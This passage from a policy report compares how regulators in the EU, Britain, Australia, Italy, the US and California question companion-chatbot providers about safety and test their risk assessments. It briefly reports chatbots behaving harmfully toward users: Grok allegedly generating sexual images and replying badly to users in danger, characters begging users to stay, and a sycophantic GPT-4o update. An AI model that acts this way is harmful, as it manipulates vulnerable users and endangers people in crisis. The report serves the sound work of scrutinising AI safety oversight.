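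X left some answers blank and gave others that the regulator considered incomplete or inaccurate. In October 2023 the regulator imposed a penalty of A$610,500 (about US$390,000). X did not pay and went to court, arguing that the notice had gone to Twitter, Inc., which had ceased to exist when it merged into X Corp. The Federal Court rejected this argument in October 2024, and X lost its appeal in July 2025, almost two and a half years after the regulator asked its questions.

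The penalty was tiny for a company that had sold for $44 billion a year earlier. If honest answers would have hurt X's reputation more than the fine hurt its finances, the fine gave it little reason to answer. The same fine would be serious for a companion app with annual revenue of $5 million, so a penalty based on revenue makes more sense.

The notice did produce some useful information. X disclosed that the share of child abuse material it detected proactively had fallen from 90% to 75% in the three months after its change of ownership, though it said the rate had since improved. Because the regulator had asked directly for a rate, outsiders got a figure they could compare over time. The regulator could also publish exactly which questions X had not answered, whereas readers of a long report designed by the company might never notice that a subject was missing.

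The merger dispute also matters for companion apps because providers can fail or change owners, as Character.AI's bankruptcy shows. Whoever takes over the product should inherit the duty to explain and the records needed to do so.

### Better reports and later enforcement

Defenders of the DSA can reasonably reply that the first reports in a new system will be poor and that companies learn. The 2026 reports give this some support. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compared their protections for children with guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. Snapchat added the recruitment of children into crime to its list of risks. Google added unhealthy relationships with chatbots and the use of AI by people thinking about suicide or self-harm.

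The reports therefore seem to improve fastest where the regulator has written down what it expects. Liberties and EPD found no substantive change on elections and public debate between the first two rounds. It is also easier to list more risks than to show that a measure works.

The better defence is that a regulator can punish a company for the poor explanation itself. In May 2026 the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for failing to properly assess the risk of illegal products. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site. The Commission had an independent organisation buy products there as an ordinary customer would. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many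 of the baby toys were dangerous.

Temu's written assessment made this case possible because the Commission could compare it with the test results. The fine also led to a plan, which the Commission accepted in October, requiring Temu to use "reliable metrics" to find out whether its measures reduce the risk, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). A regulator of companion apps could test a provider's claims in the same way, with simulated users in crisis instead of mystery shoppers.

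Successive reports can also show a lack of progress. On 3 December 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. Meta had identified the risk, but the risk remained largely unchanged over the first four annual reports, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta can still contest the finding.

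Enforcement is slow, however, when the dispute is about the quality of an assessment or a measure and not about a missing document:

| Case | Proceedings opened | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite rewards | April 2024 | Withdrawn in August 2024, no fine | 3½ months |
| Temu, risk assessment | October 2024 | €200 million fine in May 2026 | 19 months |
| X, transparency | December 2023 | €120 million fine in December 2025 | 24 months |
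| AliExpress, illegal products | March 2024 | €550 million fine in July 2026 | 28 months |
| Meta, scam advertisements | April 2024 | Preliminary finding in December 2026 | 31 months so far |

Large fines after the event may make other companies more careful, but users also need a regulator who can quickly pause a dangerous feature.

### Who chooses the risks and the measures

Critics object that each company decides what counts as a risk, how serious it is and which measures to report. The DSA limits this freedom by naming broad subjects that every platform must cover, so no platform can ignore children or mental health. But each company still decides how to describe the problem. Liberties and EPD found that platforms mostly blamed "bad actors" for threats to public debate and treated their own recommendation systems as neutral tools that these people misused. X's 2026 report acknowledged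 that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce but mostly discussed images made elsewhere, according to Scott and Jahangir. The Commission was investigating X at the time over sexual images that its own chatbot, Grok, had allegedly generated.

A companion app provider could similarly describe dependence as something that vulnerable people bring to the product. The provider would then list support pages and reminders to take a break in its report, and might never mention a character that begs users to stay.

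The authorities have done little to narrow the companies' choices. A board of national regulators publishes a yearly overview of systemic risks, but *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the first one as largely a compilation that does not connect its claims to particular sources. In that overview, the board also expressly avoided giving guidance on how to comply.

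Liberties and EPD accept that free-form reports may raise issues that a rigid template would hide. A template written in 2022, for example, would probably not have included a question about chatbots and delusions. The sensible compromise for companion apps is a short set of compulsory measurements that every provider calculates in the same way, followed by an open section on other risks. These measurements could include the rate of bad replies in a random sample of crisis conversations and the share of test accounts posing as children that the app fails to detect. The regulator could then compare providers, and a provider would have to justify any result much worse than its competitors'.

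### Chatbots under the Act

ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*), and it was still the only one in December 2026. The Commission named it a very large online search engine on 31 August, and the additional duties apply to it by January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI therefore did not yet have to produce a risk assessment in December.

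It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the assessment must cover. The designation rests on the search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations never involve a web search. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If it does not, the assessment might not cover someone who talks to ChatGPT every night about a failing marriage.

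The public will probably have to wait for the answer until OpenAI publishes its first assessment. The first platforms had to complete their assessments by August 2023 and published them about 15 months later. With the same delay, OpenAI's would appear in spring 2028.

A chatbot inside a designated platform can come under the DSA without a designation of its own, as the investigation of Grok on X shows. Most dedicated companion apps are much too small to be designated themselves. Even if all of the example app's million users lived in the EU, it would need 45 times as many before its provider had to publish a risk assessment.

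## What chatbot providers told regulators

Regulators in four countries have questioned chatbot providers without waiting for a law like the DSA. Britain and Italy used data protection law, Australia used its online safety law, and the United States used a power to study whole industries.

### Snap's My AI

Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, began considering a chatbot in January 2023 and launched My AI on 27 February. It ran on OpenAI's technology, and Snap described it in one document as an "AI best friend". At first only paying subscribers could use it, and about 35% of its daily users were aged 13 to 17. On 19 April Snap gave it to every Snapchat user in Britain.

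British law requires a company to write a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The company must describe how it uses the data, show that the use is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and set out its safeguards. Snap dated its first assessment 24 February, three days before the launch.

In May the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, asked to see the assessment. Snap called it a "live document" and declined to share it at that stage, according to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024). The ICO then formally demanded it and had complete copies of four versions by 5 June. A company should update a safety document as it learns, but that doesn't justify withholding the version it relied on at launch.

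In October 2023 the ICO provisionally found all four versions inadequate. Among other faults:

- Snap rated the likelihood and severity of each risk in a single word, without giving reasons.
- It wrote that the risks were "compounded" for teenagers, but the versions that preceded each launch contained no safeguards specific to them.
- It claimed that its internal policies virtually eliminated one privacy risk, but did not explain what the policies were.
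- It listed as a safeguard a notice telling users not to share confidential information, then moved that warning to a support page without explaining why.

The ICO proposed to order Snap to stop using British users' data for My AI until it had a compliant assessment. The order would in effect have shut down the chatbot in Britain. Snap sent a fifth version of the assessment 47 days after the ICO's proposal.

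### Why the ICO accepted the fifth version

The fifth version traced each message from the user to OpenAI and back, and explained which data went to Microsoft for advertising. It gave user numbers and covered seven risks. One was that teenagers might share too much with My AI or rely on it too heavily for emotional support, and become isolated or lonely. For each risk, Snap gave reasons for its ratings, explained how far its safeguards would help and rated the residual risk. It also listed other measures it had considered and rejected, with its reasons, which is close to what an ALARP argument requires.

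Snap added safeguards for teenagers too. It told OpenAI's model when a user was under 18, based on the lower of the user's stated and estimated ages. Parents could see whether their child was using My AI, and Snap later let them turn it off.

The ICO accepted this version because Snap had now considered the required subjects in enough detail. It did not decide whether Snap's conclusions were right. For example, Snap concluded that people would, if anything, be "more tentative" with My AI than with ordinary search services. The ICO treated this as evidence that Snap had thought about the matter, but made no finding on whether it was reasonable. The conclusion fits poorly with Snap's warning that teenagers might share too much. A reviewer of a safety case would have asked for data, such as a comparison of what the same users typed into Snapchat's search bar and into My AI.

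The ICO was applying data protection law, and its decision does not establish that My AI was safe to talk to. Snap had given the ICO a daily log of problems with the chatbot's replies, but the ICO cited the log to show what sensitive information users were sharing. Snap's risk ratings would also be hard to prove wrong. For example, Snap rated the risk of teenagers seeing unsuitable content as "high" before safeguards and "medium" after them. Unless Snap had defined "medium" with a number, no count of bad replies could show that the rating was wrong.

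### The "high" risk that Snap called an error

In all four early versions, Snap recorded the residual risk to users aged 13 to 17 as "high" and marked it "accepted". A company that finds a high residual risk must consult the ICO before it starts, and Snap had not done so.

Snap replied that the entry was a mistake. In a signed witness statement, a senior executive said that the risk had been rated medium at meetings between 22 and 24 February, but that the first version recorded this wrongly and Snap repeated the error in the next three without anyone noticing. The ICO found some inconsistency in Snap's account, and observed that such an important error had appeared in four versions despite a process that Snap called "careful, thorough and rigorous". It still accepted the explanation and found that Snap had not broken the duty to consult.

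The explanation is plausible, since Snap dated the first version on the last day of the meetings and may have written it in a hurry. But it is also damaging, because if the entry was wrong, nobody corrected the most important line about children, even when Snap extended the chatbot to all its British users. The written assessment apparently had little influence on the decision to launch. A provider can avoid such a dispute by having whoever approves a launch sign a statement of the residual risk for each group of users, with reasons, that day.

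### Four companion apps in Australia

On 16 October 2025, eSafety, the Australian regulator that had fined X, sent legal notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi. Unlike X, all four companies answered their notices, which carried penalties of up to A$825,000 a day for failing to comply, according to eSafety.

The questions covered July to September 2025 and were unusually concrete. eSafety asked how many people worked on safety, which models each app used, and what the company did when a user mentioned self-harm. It also asked about red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* summarises the answers:

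| | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust age checks | No | No | No | No |
| Trust and safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Directed users to help when it detected self-harm | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| Red-teamed every model in use | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Confirmed user reports, self-harm | 642 | 28 | None counted | 2 |
| Confirmed user reports, pornography | 3,164 | 504 | None counted | 0 |

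All the companies relied on app store ratings, users' self-declared ages, or both. Chai took no action even when it found users below its own minimum age.

Nomi had seven employees and said that some staff time went into safety, although nobody was dedicated to it. Character.AI had 37 safety staff, 16 of whom were moderators. With about 20 million users (SiliconANGLE, 2025), the company had one moderator for every 1.25 million users.

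A safeguard marked "yes" in the table may still be weak. Character.AI referred adults to sources of help when their messages matched a list of terms about suicide or self-harm. An adult who only hinted at a plan would probably not have been referred. In the version for under-18s, software also checked the chatbot's replies.

Nomi argued that a well-trained model learns to recognise distress and respond with empathy, so it needed no separate detector. Nomi gave no evidence for this, and MIRROR-Eval gives a reason to doubt it: Grok usually recognised the danger and still replied badly. Chai rejected sentiment analysis, which looks for negative emotion in a user's messages, as unsuitable for fiction, and tried to identify the user's intent instead. That is a sensible way to avoid interrupting a horror writer, but Chai would still need to show how often its software mistakes a real plan for a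 story.

eSafety also asked for the error rate of every detection tool, and no company supplied a usable set of figures. Chub AI had none. Nomi had once known the rates for some tools but no longer recorded them. Chai described its rates as high, medium or low. Character.AI said that its methods did not translate into an error rate, yet one of the things it measured was recall, another name for sensitivity, so it could at least have reported the share of real cases that its tools missed.

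### How far to trust the answers

The counts of user reports are a poor guide to which app is safest, because each company counted only reports that it had confirmed as breaches of its own rules. Chub AI's rules did not specifically prohibit encouraging self-harm, so it had no such breaches to confirm. Another provider could reduce its count to zero by removing that prohibition from its terms of service.

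Comparing each category's share of reports does not solve this problem. With child sexual abuse material included in the totals, self-harm made up 12% of Character.AI's confirmed reports and 5% of Chai's, a proportional reporting ratio of 2.3. But the two companies had different rules, users and staff reviewing the reports, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

eSafety did not test the companies' claims, and its summary is sometimes inconsistent. It concludes that Chai did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm, but it also quotes Chai as saying that a special model gave them "resources and de-escalation". One passage implies that Nomi failed to check replies for self-harm on 17% of its models, and another puts the figure at 83%. Publishing the companies' own answers beside the summary would have let readers see which was right. A few test conversations could have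 settled the question about Chai.

### What the notices changed

All four companies made or promised changes, and eSafety welcomed several of them as positive developments since the notices. The timing of the changes suggests that other pressures mattered at least as much as the notices did.

Chub AI blocked Australian users on 1 October 2025, 15 days before eSafety sent the notices. Earlier contact with eSafety may have contributed, as may the industry codes it had recently registered on children's access to harmful material. Before the block, Australians who searched for certain characters saw a message that the law restricted some content, followed by "Please use a VPN" (a tool that hides a user's location). Some may therefore have known how to get around the block.

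Chai ended free access in Australia on 8 March 2026. The last of the new codes took effect the next day, and a company that defies a direction to comply with them risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. The codes explain the timing better than a notice sent five months earlier does. A subscription is a weak age check, since a teenager may be able to pay with a parent's card.

Character.AI made the largest change. On 29 October 2025, less than two weeks after the notices, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit minors to two hours a day and gradually lower that limit. It would also introduce age assurance, according to Fortune (2025). Australian users got the age checks in early 2026.

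The company attributed the decision to news reports, questions from regulators, and feedback from safety experts and parents. *Character.AI to stop children from chatting with bots after regulatory feedback* (Hersey and Whitford, 2025) reports that American authorities had been putting pressure on the company. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) also points to a growing number of lawsuits. SiliconANGLE expected the app to lose about 10% of its users, or two million people, because of the change. The app had fewer than 160,000 monthly users in Australia, so the Australian notice was probably a small part of the reason for the decision.

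Character.AI's statement also referred to concerns about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Much of what the company told eSafety about protecting teenagers dealt with filters. Even perfect filters would not resolve a concern about dependence, so the company would need outcome evidence to address it.

Nomi promised further age checks. Some time after September 2025, it also added a hidden instruction telling every character to reject child sexual abuse material and the encouragement of self-harm. A direct question might prompt an easy fix like this, but so might the codes, which also applied to Nomi.

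eSafety could estimate the effect of its notices by comparing these four apps with similar ones that received no notice but had to follow the same codes. If the four improved more over the same months, the notices probably helped. The comparison would be stronger if eSafety chose the recipients of its next notices at random from a list of popular apps.

### Replika in Italy

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop using Italian users' data, and in 2025 it fined the company €5 million. In *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, Mills (2026) uses the case to argue that age verification is the most immediate legal test for companion apps.

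Luka said that Replika was not for minors, but at the time of the order it had no mechanism to keep them out. Luka also failed to identify a valid legal ground for how it used people's data. European data protection law requires a company to be able to show that it complies, so the authority did not have to prove that Replika had harmed a child.

The fine is therefore good evidence that Luka had not supported its claim about who used the app, but it does not show whether Replika made anyone lonelier or more dependent. The example app's main claim would also be unsupported if its provider had no evidence that the users were adults.

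### The American orders

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots. According to the FTC, the companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Each had 45 days to reply, and a company official had to swear to the answers.

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* has 23 numbered items, many of them with long lists of further questions. They come closer to the contents of a safety case than anything the other regulators asked for. Each company had to supply:

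- the measurements and thresholds it used to decide whether each version was ready for release, and the job title of whoever approved it
- every safeguard it had considered or tested, and its reasons for rejecting any of them
- the number of complaints each month, by topic and age group
- all research linking the product to harm, with the date each study began
- concerns that employees had raised about harm, and what the company did about them.

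The FTC also asked how many minutes a day people spent on each product at the median, 75th and 95th percentiles. An average would have hidden the heaviest users, who may be most at risk. In the example app, the top 5% of users would be 50,000 people.

The demand for research would have covered studies like Facebook's on teenagers, whether or not the results were favourable. Answers to the question about rejected safeguards could show whether a company had turned down an easy precaution, such as a reminder to take a break. The order requires a company to disclose its threshold for release, but not to argue why users should accept the risk that remains.

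By early December 2026, nearly 15 months after the orders, the FTC did not appear to have published any findings from the companies' answers. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) says such studies usually end in a staff report, so one may still come. But the FTC has promised to report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or without names, so parents may learn that some companies had no threshold for release, but not which ones.

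The study also has no specific law enforcement purpose. A company that refuses to answer can end up in court, but one that truthfully describes poor safeguards faces no direct penalty, which may encourage honesty. However, DLA Piper notes that such studies can shape later enforcement, so companies still have reason to word their answers carefully. In October 2026 the FTC issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic as part of a response to wider concerns about advanced AI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

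Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors soon after it received its order, and a year later it was bankrupt. On 4 November 2026 a court approved the bidding rules for selling its assets, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Disney had already agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent licence to the company's intellectual property. Any findings about Character.AI will therefore describe an earlier version of a product that may by then have a new owner or no longer exist.

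### Which approach worked best

| Case | Questions | Timing | What the public learned | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snap, Britain | Four broad subjects | Assessment due before launch, examined afterwards | A detailed decision, partly redacted | An order to stop using British users' data for My AI |
| Four apps, Australia | Specific, with many figures | After launch, about the previous three months | A summary of each named company's answers | Up to A$825,000 a day for not complying |
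| Replika, Italy | Legal grounds and age checks | After launch | The company's failures and the fine | A ban on using data, then €5 million |
| Seven companies, United States | The most detailed | After launch, mostly covering the period since January 2022 | No findings so far | Court action for not answering |

Specific questions made evasion easier to see. Snap could fill in the required headings with one-word ratings, and the ICO took months to establish why that was inadequate. When eSafety asked for a number of staff, the answer "zero" was clear. Chai's answer of "high, medium or low" was just as revealing, because eSafety had asked for a rate.

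The Australian answers were useful largely because they were published. A parent could learn that Nomi had no dedicated safety staff, and a competitor could see what the others lacked. The FTC probably has much better information about larger companies, but the public can't use it to choose an app or challenge a claim. Some secrecy is justified, since a published list of blocked words would help people avoid the filter, but a complaint count or an error rate would reveal much less.

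The ICO's threat to stop My AI led Snap to produce a much better assessment in less than seven weeks. But a threatened company improves whatever the regulator measures, and here the ICO judged the quality of the assessment. Snap could satisfy the ICO without showing that teenagers received fewer bad replies. A regulator that wants safer conversations has to base its threat on the rate of bad replies or another measure of harm.

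Timing was a weakness in every case. British and EU data protection law requires a written assessment before a company begins a high-risk use of personal data. But Snap did not have to send its assessment to anyone before launch, and it dated the first version only three days earlier. A companion app provider should have to submit its safety case some weeks before launch, so that the regulator can ask questions while the launch is still easy to delay.

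## What the law now makes providers show

California will soon require providers to write a risk assessment before launching some companion apps, but they will not have to send it to anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026 with other bills on children's internet use, as Lecher reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). It is called Adam's Law in honour of Adam Raine. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027.

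The law builds on SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025 and which protects users of any age. SB 243 requires providers to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and publish details of the protocol. From July 2027, providers must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, such as meeting a user's social needs, so the definition can include ChatGPT and Gemini, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Adam's Law uses the same definition.

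### Who has to comply

*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that a provider must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. The main method of determining age is a signal from the device. From 2027, parents who set up a phone or computer for a child will be able to have it send apps the child's age bracket, such as 13 to 16. A child who borrows a parent's phone will still look like an adult, and the law does not require the provider to estimate how often that happens.

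Providers that bar children have few other duties. The full text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, applies the risk assessment, the audit and the crisis rules only to providers that admit children. A provider that bars children must check ages and publish a high-level description of how it does so.

The example app is for adults, so its provider would not have to write a risk assessment. California would make it publish an outline of its age checks and its suicide protocol, and report how often it referred users to crisis services. False alarms inflate that count. None of these documents would show how often the chatbot replies badly to a suicidal adult. If 5,000 minors got past the age check, nobody would have had to assess the app's risks to them.

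### The harms and the risk assessment

Adam's Law covers four kinds of harm caused by a child's use of the chatbot:

- foreseeable physical or financial harm
- psychological or emotional harm that is both severe and foreseeable, judged by its effect on "a reasonable child"
- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy
- illegal discrimination.

Suicide and self-harm fall under physical harm, so they count however vulnerable the child was. Emotional harm is harder to establish. A lonely 14-year-old who gradually stops seeing friends may not be severely harmed. A provider could also argue that a reasonable child would not have reacted that way, because the definition is based on an ordinary child rather than the children most likely to be hurt.

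Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a provider that allows children to use its chatbots must document a "comprehensive" risk assessment. The assessment must summarise the results of any evaluation of each covered harm and describe the methods in general terms. It must cite the public benchmarks (shared sets of test questions) and research the provider consulted, and describe any other tests. A provider that used only public benchmarks must justify running no other tests.

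This justification is the closest the law comes to requiring an argument. It addresses a weakness of public benchmarks, which usually test the bare model and not the whole app. Developers can also train a model to do well on questions they have already seen. But the law sets no standard for the justification, so a provider might write only that the benchmarks are widely used.

The words "any evaluation" leave another gap. A provider that never tested for emotional harm has no results to summarise and could claim to have complied. A prosecutor could reply that an assessment without such testing is not comprehensive, but a court would have to decide.

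The provider must also take and document measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks identified in the assessment. The word "reasonably" could have some of the effect of Britain's ALARP rule, because a prosecutor could point to a cheap precaution that the provider ignored. But the requirement covers only identified risks, so a provider that looks less carefully has to mitigate fewer of them.

The assessment is due before a release, so a chatbot already on sale in July 2027 doesn't need one until its next substantial modification. The law defines this as an update that materially changes what the chatbot does or how well it does it. The provider makes the initial judgement about whether an update qualifies. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update shows that a provider can badly misjudge a change.

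### Fixed rules for children

Much of Adam's Law consists of specific design rules. For children, the app must by default turn off push notifications and memory of earlier conversations, and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. For users aged 16 and over, the memory rule has an exception for providers with effective controls against the weakening of safeguards, such as limits on long conversations. The provider must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from:

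- encouraging self-harm
- expressing romantic interest in a child
- claiming to feel emotion
- discouraging breaks
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

Several of these rules fit the evidence on long conversations and manipulative goodbyes. The two-hour limit has less support, because the trials that linked heavy use to loneliness did not assign people to heavy use.

The design rules also have the strongest enforcement. A child who suffers actual harm because a provider broke them can sue for damages, but only a public prosecutor can sue over a missing or careless risk assessment. The penalty is up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If a provider negligently skipped its age checks and a court counted 5,000 children as affected, the maximum would be $25 million. It is less clear how many children a bad risk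 assessment affects.

### The audit

Providers that admit children must have an independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before launch for chatbots released after that date, and another every two years. They also need one before a substantial modification if their own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. Because an audit could delay the release, providers have an incentive to conclude that the risk has not increased.

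The law contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on a separate bill, AB 1405. CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, on 9 September 2026. Ordinary Californian laws passed in 2026 take effect on 1 January 2027, which meets the condition for the second version.

The version that will now lapse required the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. The surviving version leaves the auditor's conduct to AB 1405, which requires only a signed statement that the audit followed that law. But according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the law also requires the auditor's report to describe the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in evidence or access. The report should also suggest remedies for deficiencies where appropriate.

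Licensed accounting firms can meet most of these requirements by covering the required subjects and following their own profession's standards. Californian audits may therefore repeat the kind of document checks that accounting firms carried out under the EU's Digital Services Act. Adam's Law makes this more likely by requiring the auditor to report whether the provider "established and adhered to policies and practices" to comply. The auditor must describe how the provider tested its safeguards but need not hold any test conversations with the chatbot.

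The first audits are due on 1 January 2029, which is also the state's deadline for opening the registry. AB 1405's detailed rules on independence apply to registered auditors. If the registry opens on that day, an auditor who finished in 2028 would have to be independent but would apparently not be bound by those rules.

| Document | What the attorney general receives | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
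| Risk assessment | Nothing automatically | Nothing |
| Audit report | A summary from the provider; the full report only on request, "for cause" | A high-level summary |
| Child safety policy | The published version | A high-level description of safeguards |

The provider writes both audit summaries. A responsible officer must attest that the attorney general's version is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. If the attorney general obtains the full report, it stays confidential. A parent could therefore read that an auditor reviewed the crisis protocol without learning how often it failed.

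### Which apps escape the audit

Until 2032, the audit does not apply to a provider whose gross revenue was below $500 million in the previous year. To reach that level, the example app would need $500 a year from each of its million users, and Character.AI would have needed an average of $25 from each of its 20 million. The exemption probably covers Character.AI, Replika, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI, along with almost every other company that mainly sells companionship.

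OpenAI, Google, Meta and Snap earn far more than $500 million, so in the first years California will mostly audit general assistants, even though companion apps generally did much worse in MIRROR-Eval. Grok, which also did badly, is a partial exception because it belongs to a large company. The section mentions only the operator's revenue, not a parent company's, so a large company might argue that a small subsidiary qualifies.

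American Innovators Network, which represents startups, had objected that audits and risk assessments would cost small companies disproportionately. That is a fair concern for a company as small as Nomi. But a small company can have millions of vulnerable users, so a threshold based on the number of users would reflect the danger better. California could also have given small providers a cheaper audit, such as a few hundred standard test conversations run by the state. Providers that are exempt but admit children must still write the risk assessment.

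### Compared with a safety case

| In a safety case | In Adam's Law |
|---|---|
| A main claim with a level of acceptable harm | Not required |
| The users covered | Children only |
| Behavioural evidence | A summary of any evaluation results |
| Outcome evidence | Not required |
| Reasons why the evidence supports the claim | Only a justification for relying solely on public benchmarks |
| Defeaters | Not required, though the auditor must state the audit's limitations |
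| Residual risk | Not required |
| Monitoring | A channel for reporting incidents, and a new assessment after a substantial modification |

Suppose a provider tests its app with simulated 15-year-olds and finds that 4% of crisis conversations contain a harmful reply. It adds a filter, which cuts the rate to 3%, and records the test, the method and the filter. The law does not require it to state the 3% rate or explain why a parent should accept that rate. The provider might still lose in court if a better filter was readily available, but the case would probably begin after a child had been hurt.

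A provider could use the same document as the first draft of a safety case. The provider already has to gather test results and describe its safeguards. It would still need to state a limit, show that real conversations resemble the tests, and justify accepting the harm that remains.

### The duty that lasted eleven days

An earlier version of the bill, dated 17 August 2026, came much closer to requiring this. It gave every provider a duty to ensure that its chatbot did not pose an unreasonable risk of a covered harm to a minor. An amendment on 28 August removed the duty, and both houses passed the bill three days later, by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 69 to 4 in the Assembly.

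| | 25 June | 17 August | 28 August (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty to prevent unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |
| Assess the likelihood of harm | Yes | No | No |
| Use data from actual use | Yes | No | No |
| Mitigate risks | Any risk to children | No separate requirement | Risks identified in the assessment |
| First audit due | 180 days after new state regulations | July 2027 | January 2029 |
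| Access to the audit | Confidential report to the attorney general, with yearly public summaries | Full report to the attorney general, redacted copy online | Summaries for both |

No version contained all the parts of a safety case. The June version would have required providers to estimate the likelihood of harm, but not to keep the risk below any level. The mid-August version would have required them to avoid unreasonable risk, but would have let them omit the likelihood of harm from their written assessments. Together, the two requirements would have supplied most of a safety case's main claim.

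The final amendments also removed an obligation to notify the attorney general within 12 hours about a child's death or serious self-harm. The provider must now notify a parent, if practicable, and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. The state will set up a public complaints channel by 2028, but it may first learn of a death from a newspaper or a lawsuit.

The analysis prepared for the final Senate vote does not mention the dropped duty. Staff had told the Assembly that the 17 August bill would ensure that chatbots do not pose unreasonable risks to children. They described the final bill as ensuring that chatbots "are safe for children", which is a stronger claim, although the final text has less to support it. The law leaves other legal duties intact, so families can still sue for negligence or product liability, as the Raines have done.

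### Other states

Eleven other states have passed companion chatbot laws, which Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compare in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The comparison predates Adam's Law, so it covers SB 243 for California. New York's and Hawaii's laws are in force, and those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All eleven require providers to tell users they are talking to an AI, and to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help.

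The laws differ in how much more they require. New York and Rhode Island have no additional rules for minors. Colorado and Georgia require commercially reasonable methods of estimating age, though Georgia ties this to the risk of sexually explicit content. Oregon requires providers to follow clinical best practice in deciding how the chatbot should respond to someone who remains suicidal after receiving a hotline number. A provider could meet most of these duties by describing a procedure, without showing that it works.

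Connecticut's law is the most far-reaching, banning providers from offering minors a companion chatbot that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions. Governor Newsom vetoed a similar California bill, AB 1064, in 2025 because he thought it might amount to a total ban for minors. His objection is strong, because hardly any provider could comply unless courts read "capable" to mean more than barely possible. A limit on how often the chatbot behaves harmfully would avoid this problem.

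South Carolina goes further on public disclosure. Its 2026 law on the design of online services for minors, which is not specific to chatbots, requires yearly public reports by independent auditors. Outsiders can use these reports to compare companies, though how informative they are depends on the auditors' tests.

### China's draft and the FDA

China's internet regulator published draft rules on humanlike AI services in December 2025. They would have required providers to assess a service's safety and report to the provincial regulator once it reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The example app would meet either threshold, but California's revenue test would probably exempt it. The draft also protected adults, calling for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and for a person to take over when a user explicitly spoke of suicide. With 1,500 crisis conversations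 a week, the example app would need someone to take over about nine times an hour, before counting false alarms.

Providers of chatbots that offer therapy must meet stricter requirements in the United States. Adam's Law requires providers to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless it is designed for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a medical device. Whether a product is a device depends mainly on its intended use, which the FDA judges largely by the maker's claims. If the provider of the example app advertised it as a treatment for depression, the provider would normally have to show the FDA that the app was safe and effective for patients with depression. For a new kind of treatment, that would probably require a clinical trial.

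When the FDA's advisers discussed mental health devices based on generative AI in November 2025, the agency had not authorised any. The FDA can approve a maker's plan for future updates in advance, which would suit a chatbot that changes every few weeks. If the provider marketed the same chatbot as a friend instead, the provider would need neither a trial nor an approved plan, even if depressed users told the chatbot the same things.

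### Rules, disclosure or a duty of care

Supporters and opponents of Adam's Law disagreed about how much a legislature should decide for the provider. The teachers' union CFT asked for a clear ban on programming chatbots to simulate friendship or intimacy with children. The Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted to ban unpredictable rewards that keep children using the product. Specific rules like these are easy to enforce because anyone can check whether an app complies, for example by seeing whether it sends notifications.

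TechNet, a technology trade association, objected that the time limits in an earlier version of the bill treated every product alike. A 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork would face the same limits as a child talking to a romantic character. TechNet argued that the provider's own risk assessment was the right way to adapt safeguards to each product. This would be a good argument if the provider had to show in the assessment that the remaining risk was acceptable. Without that requirement, the provider could assess the risk and keep the notifications anyway.

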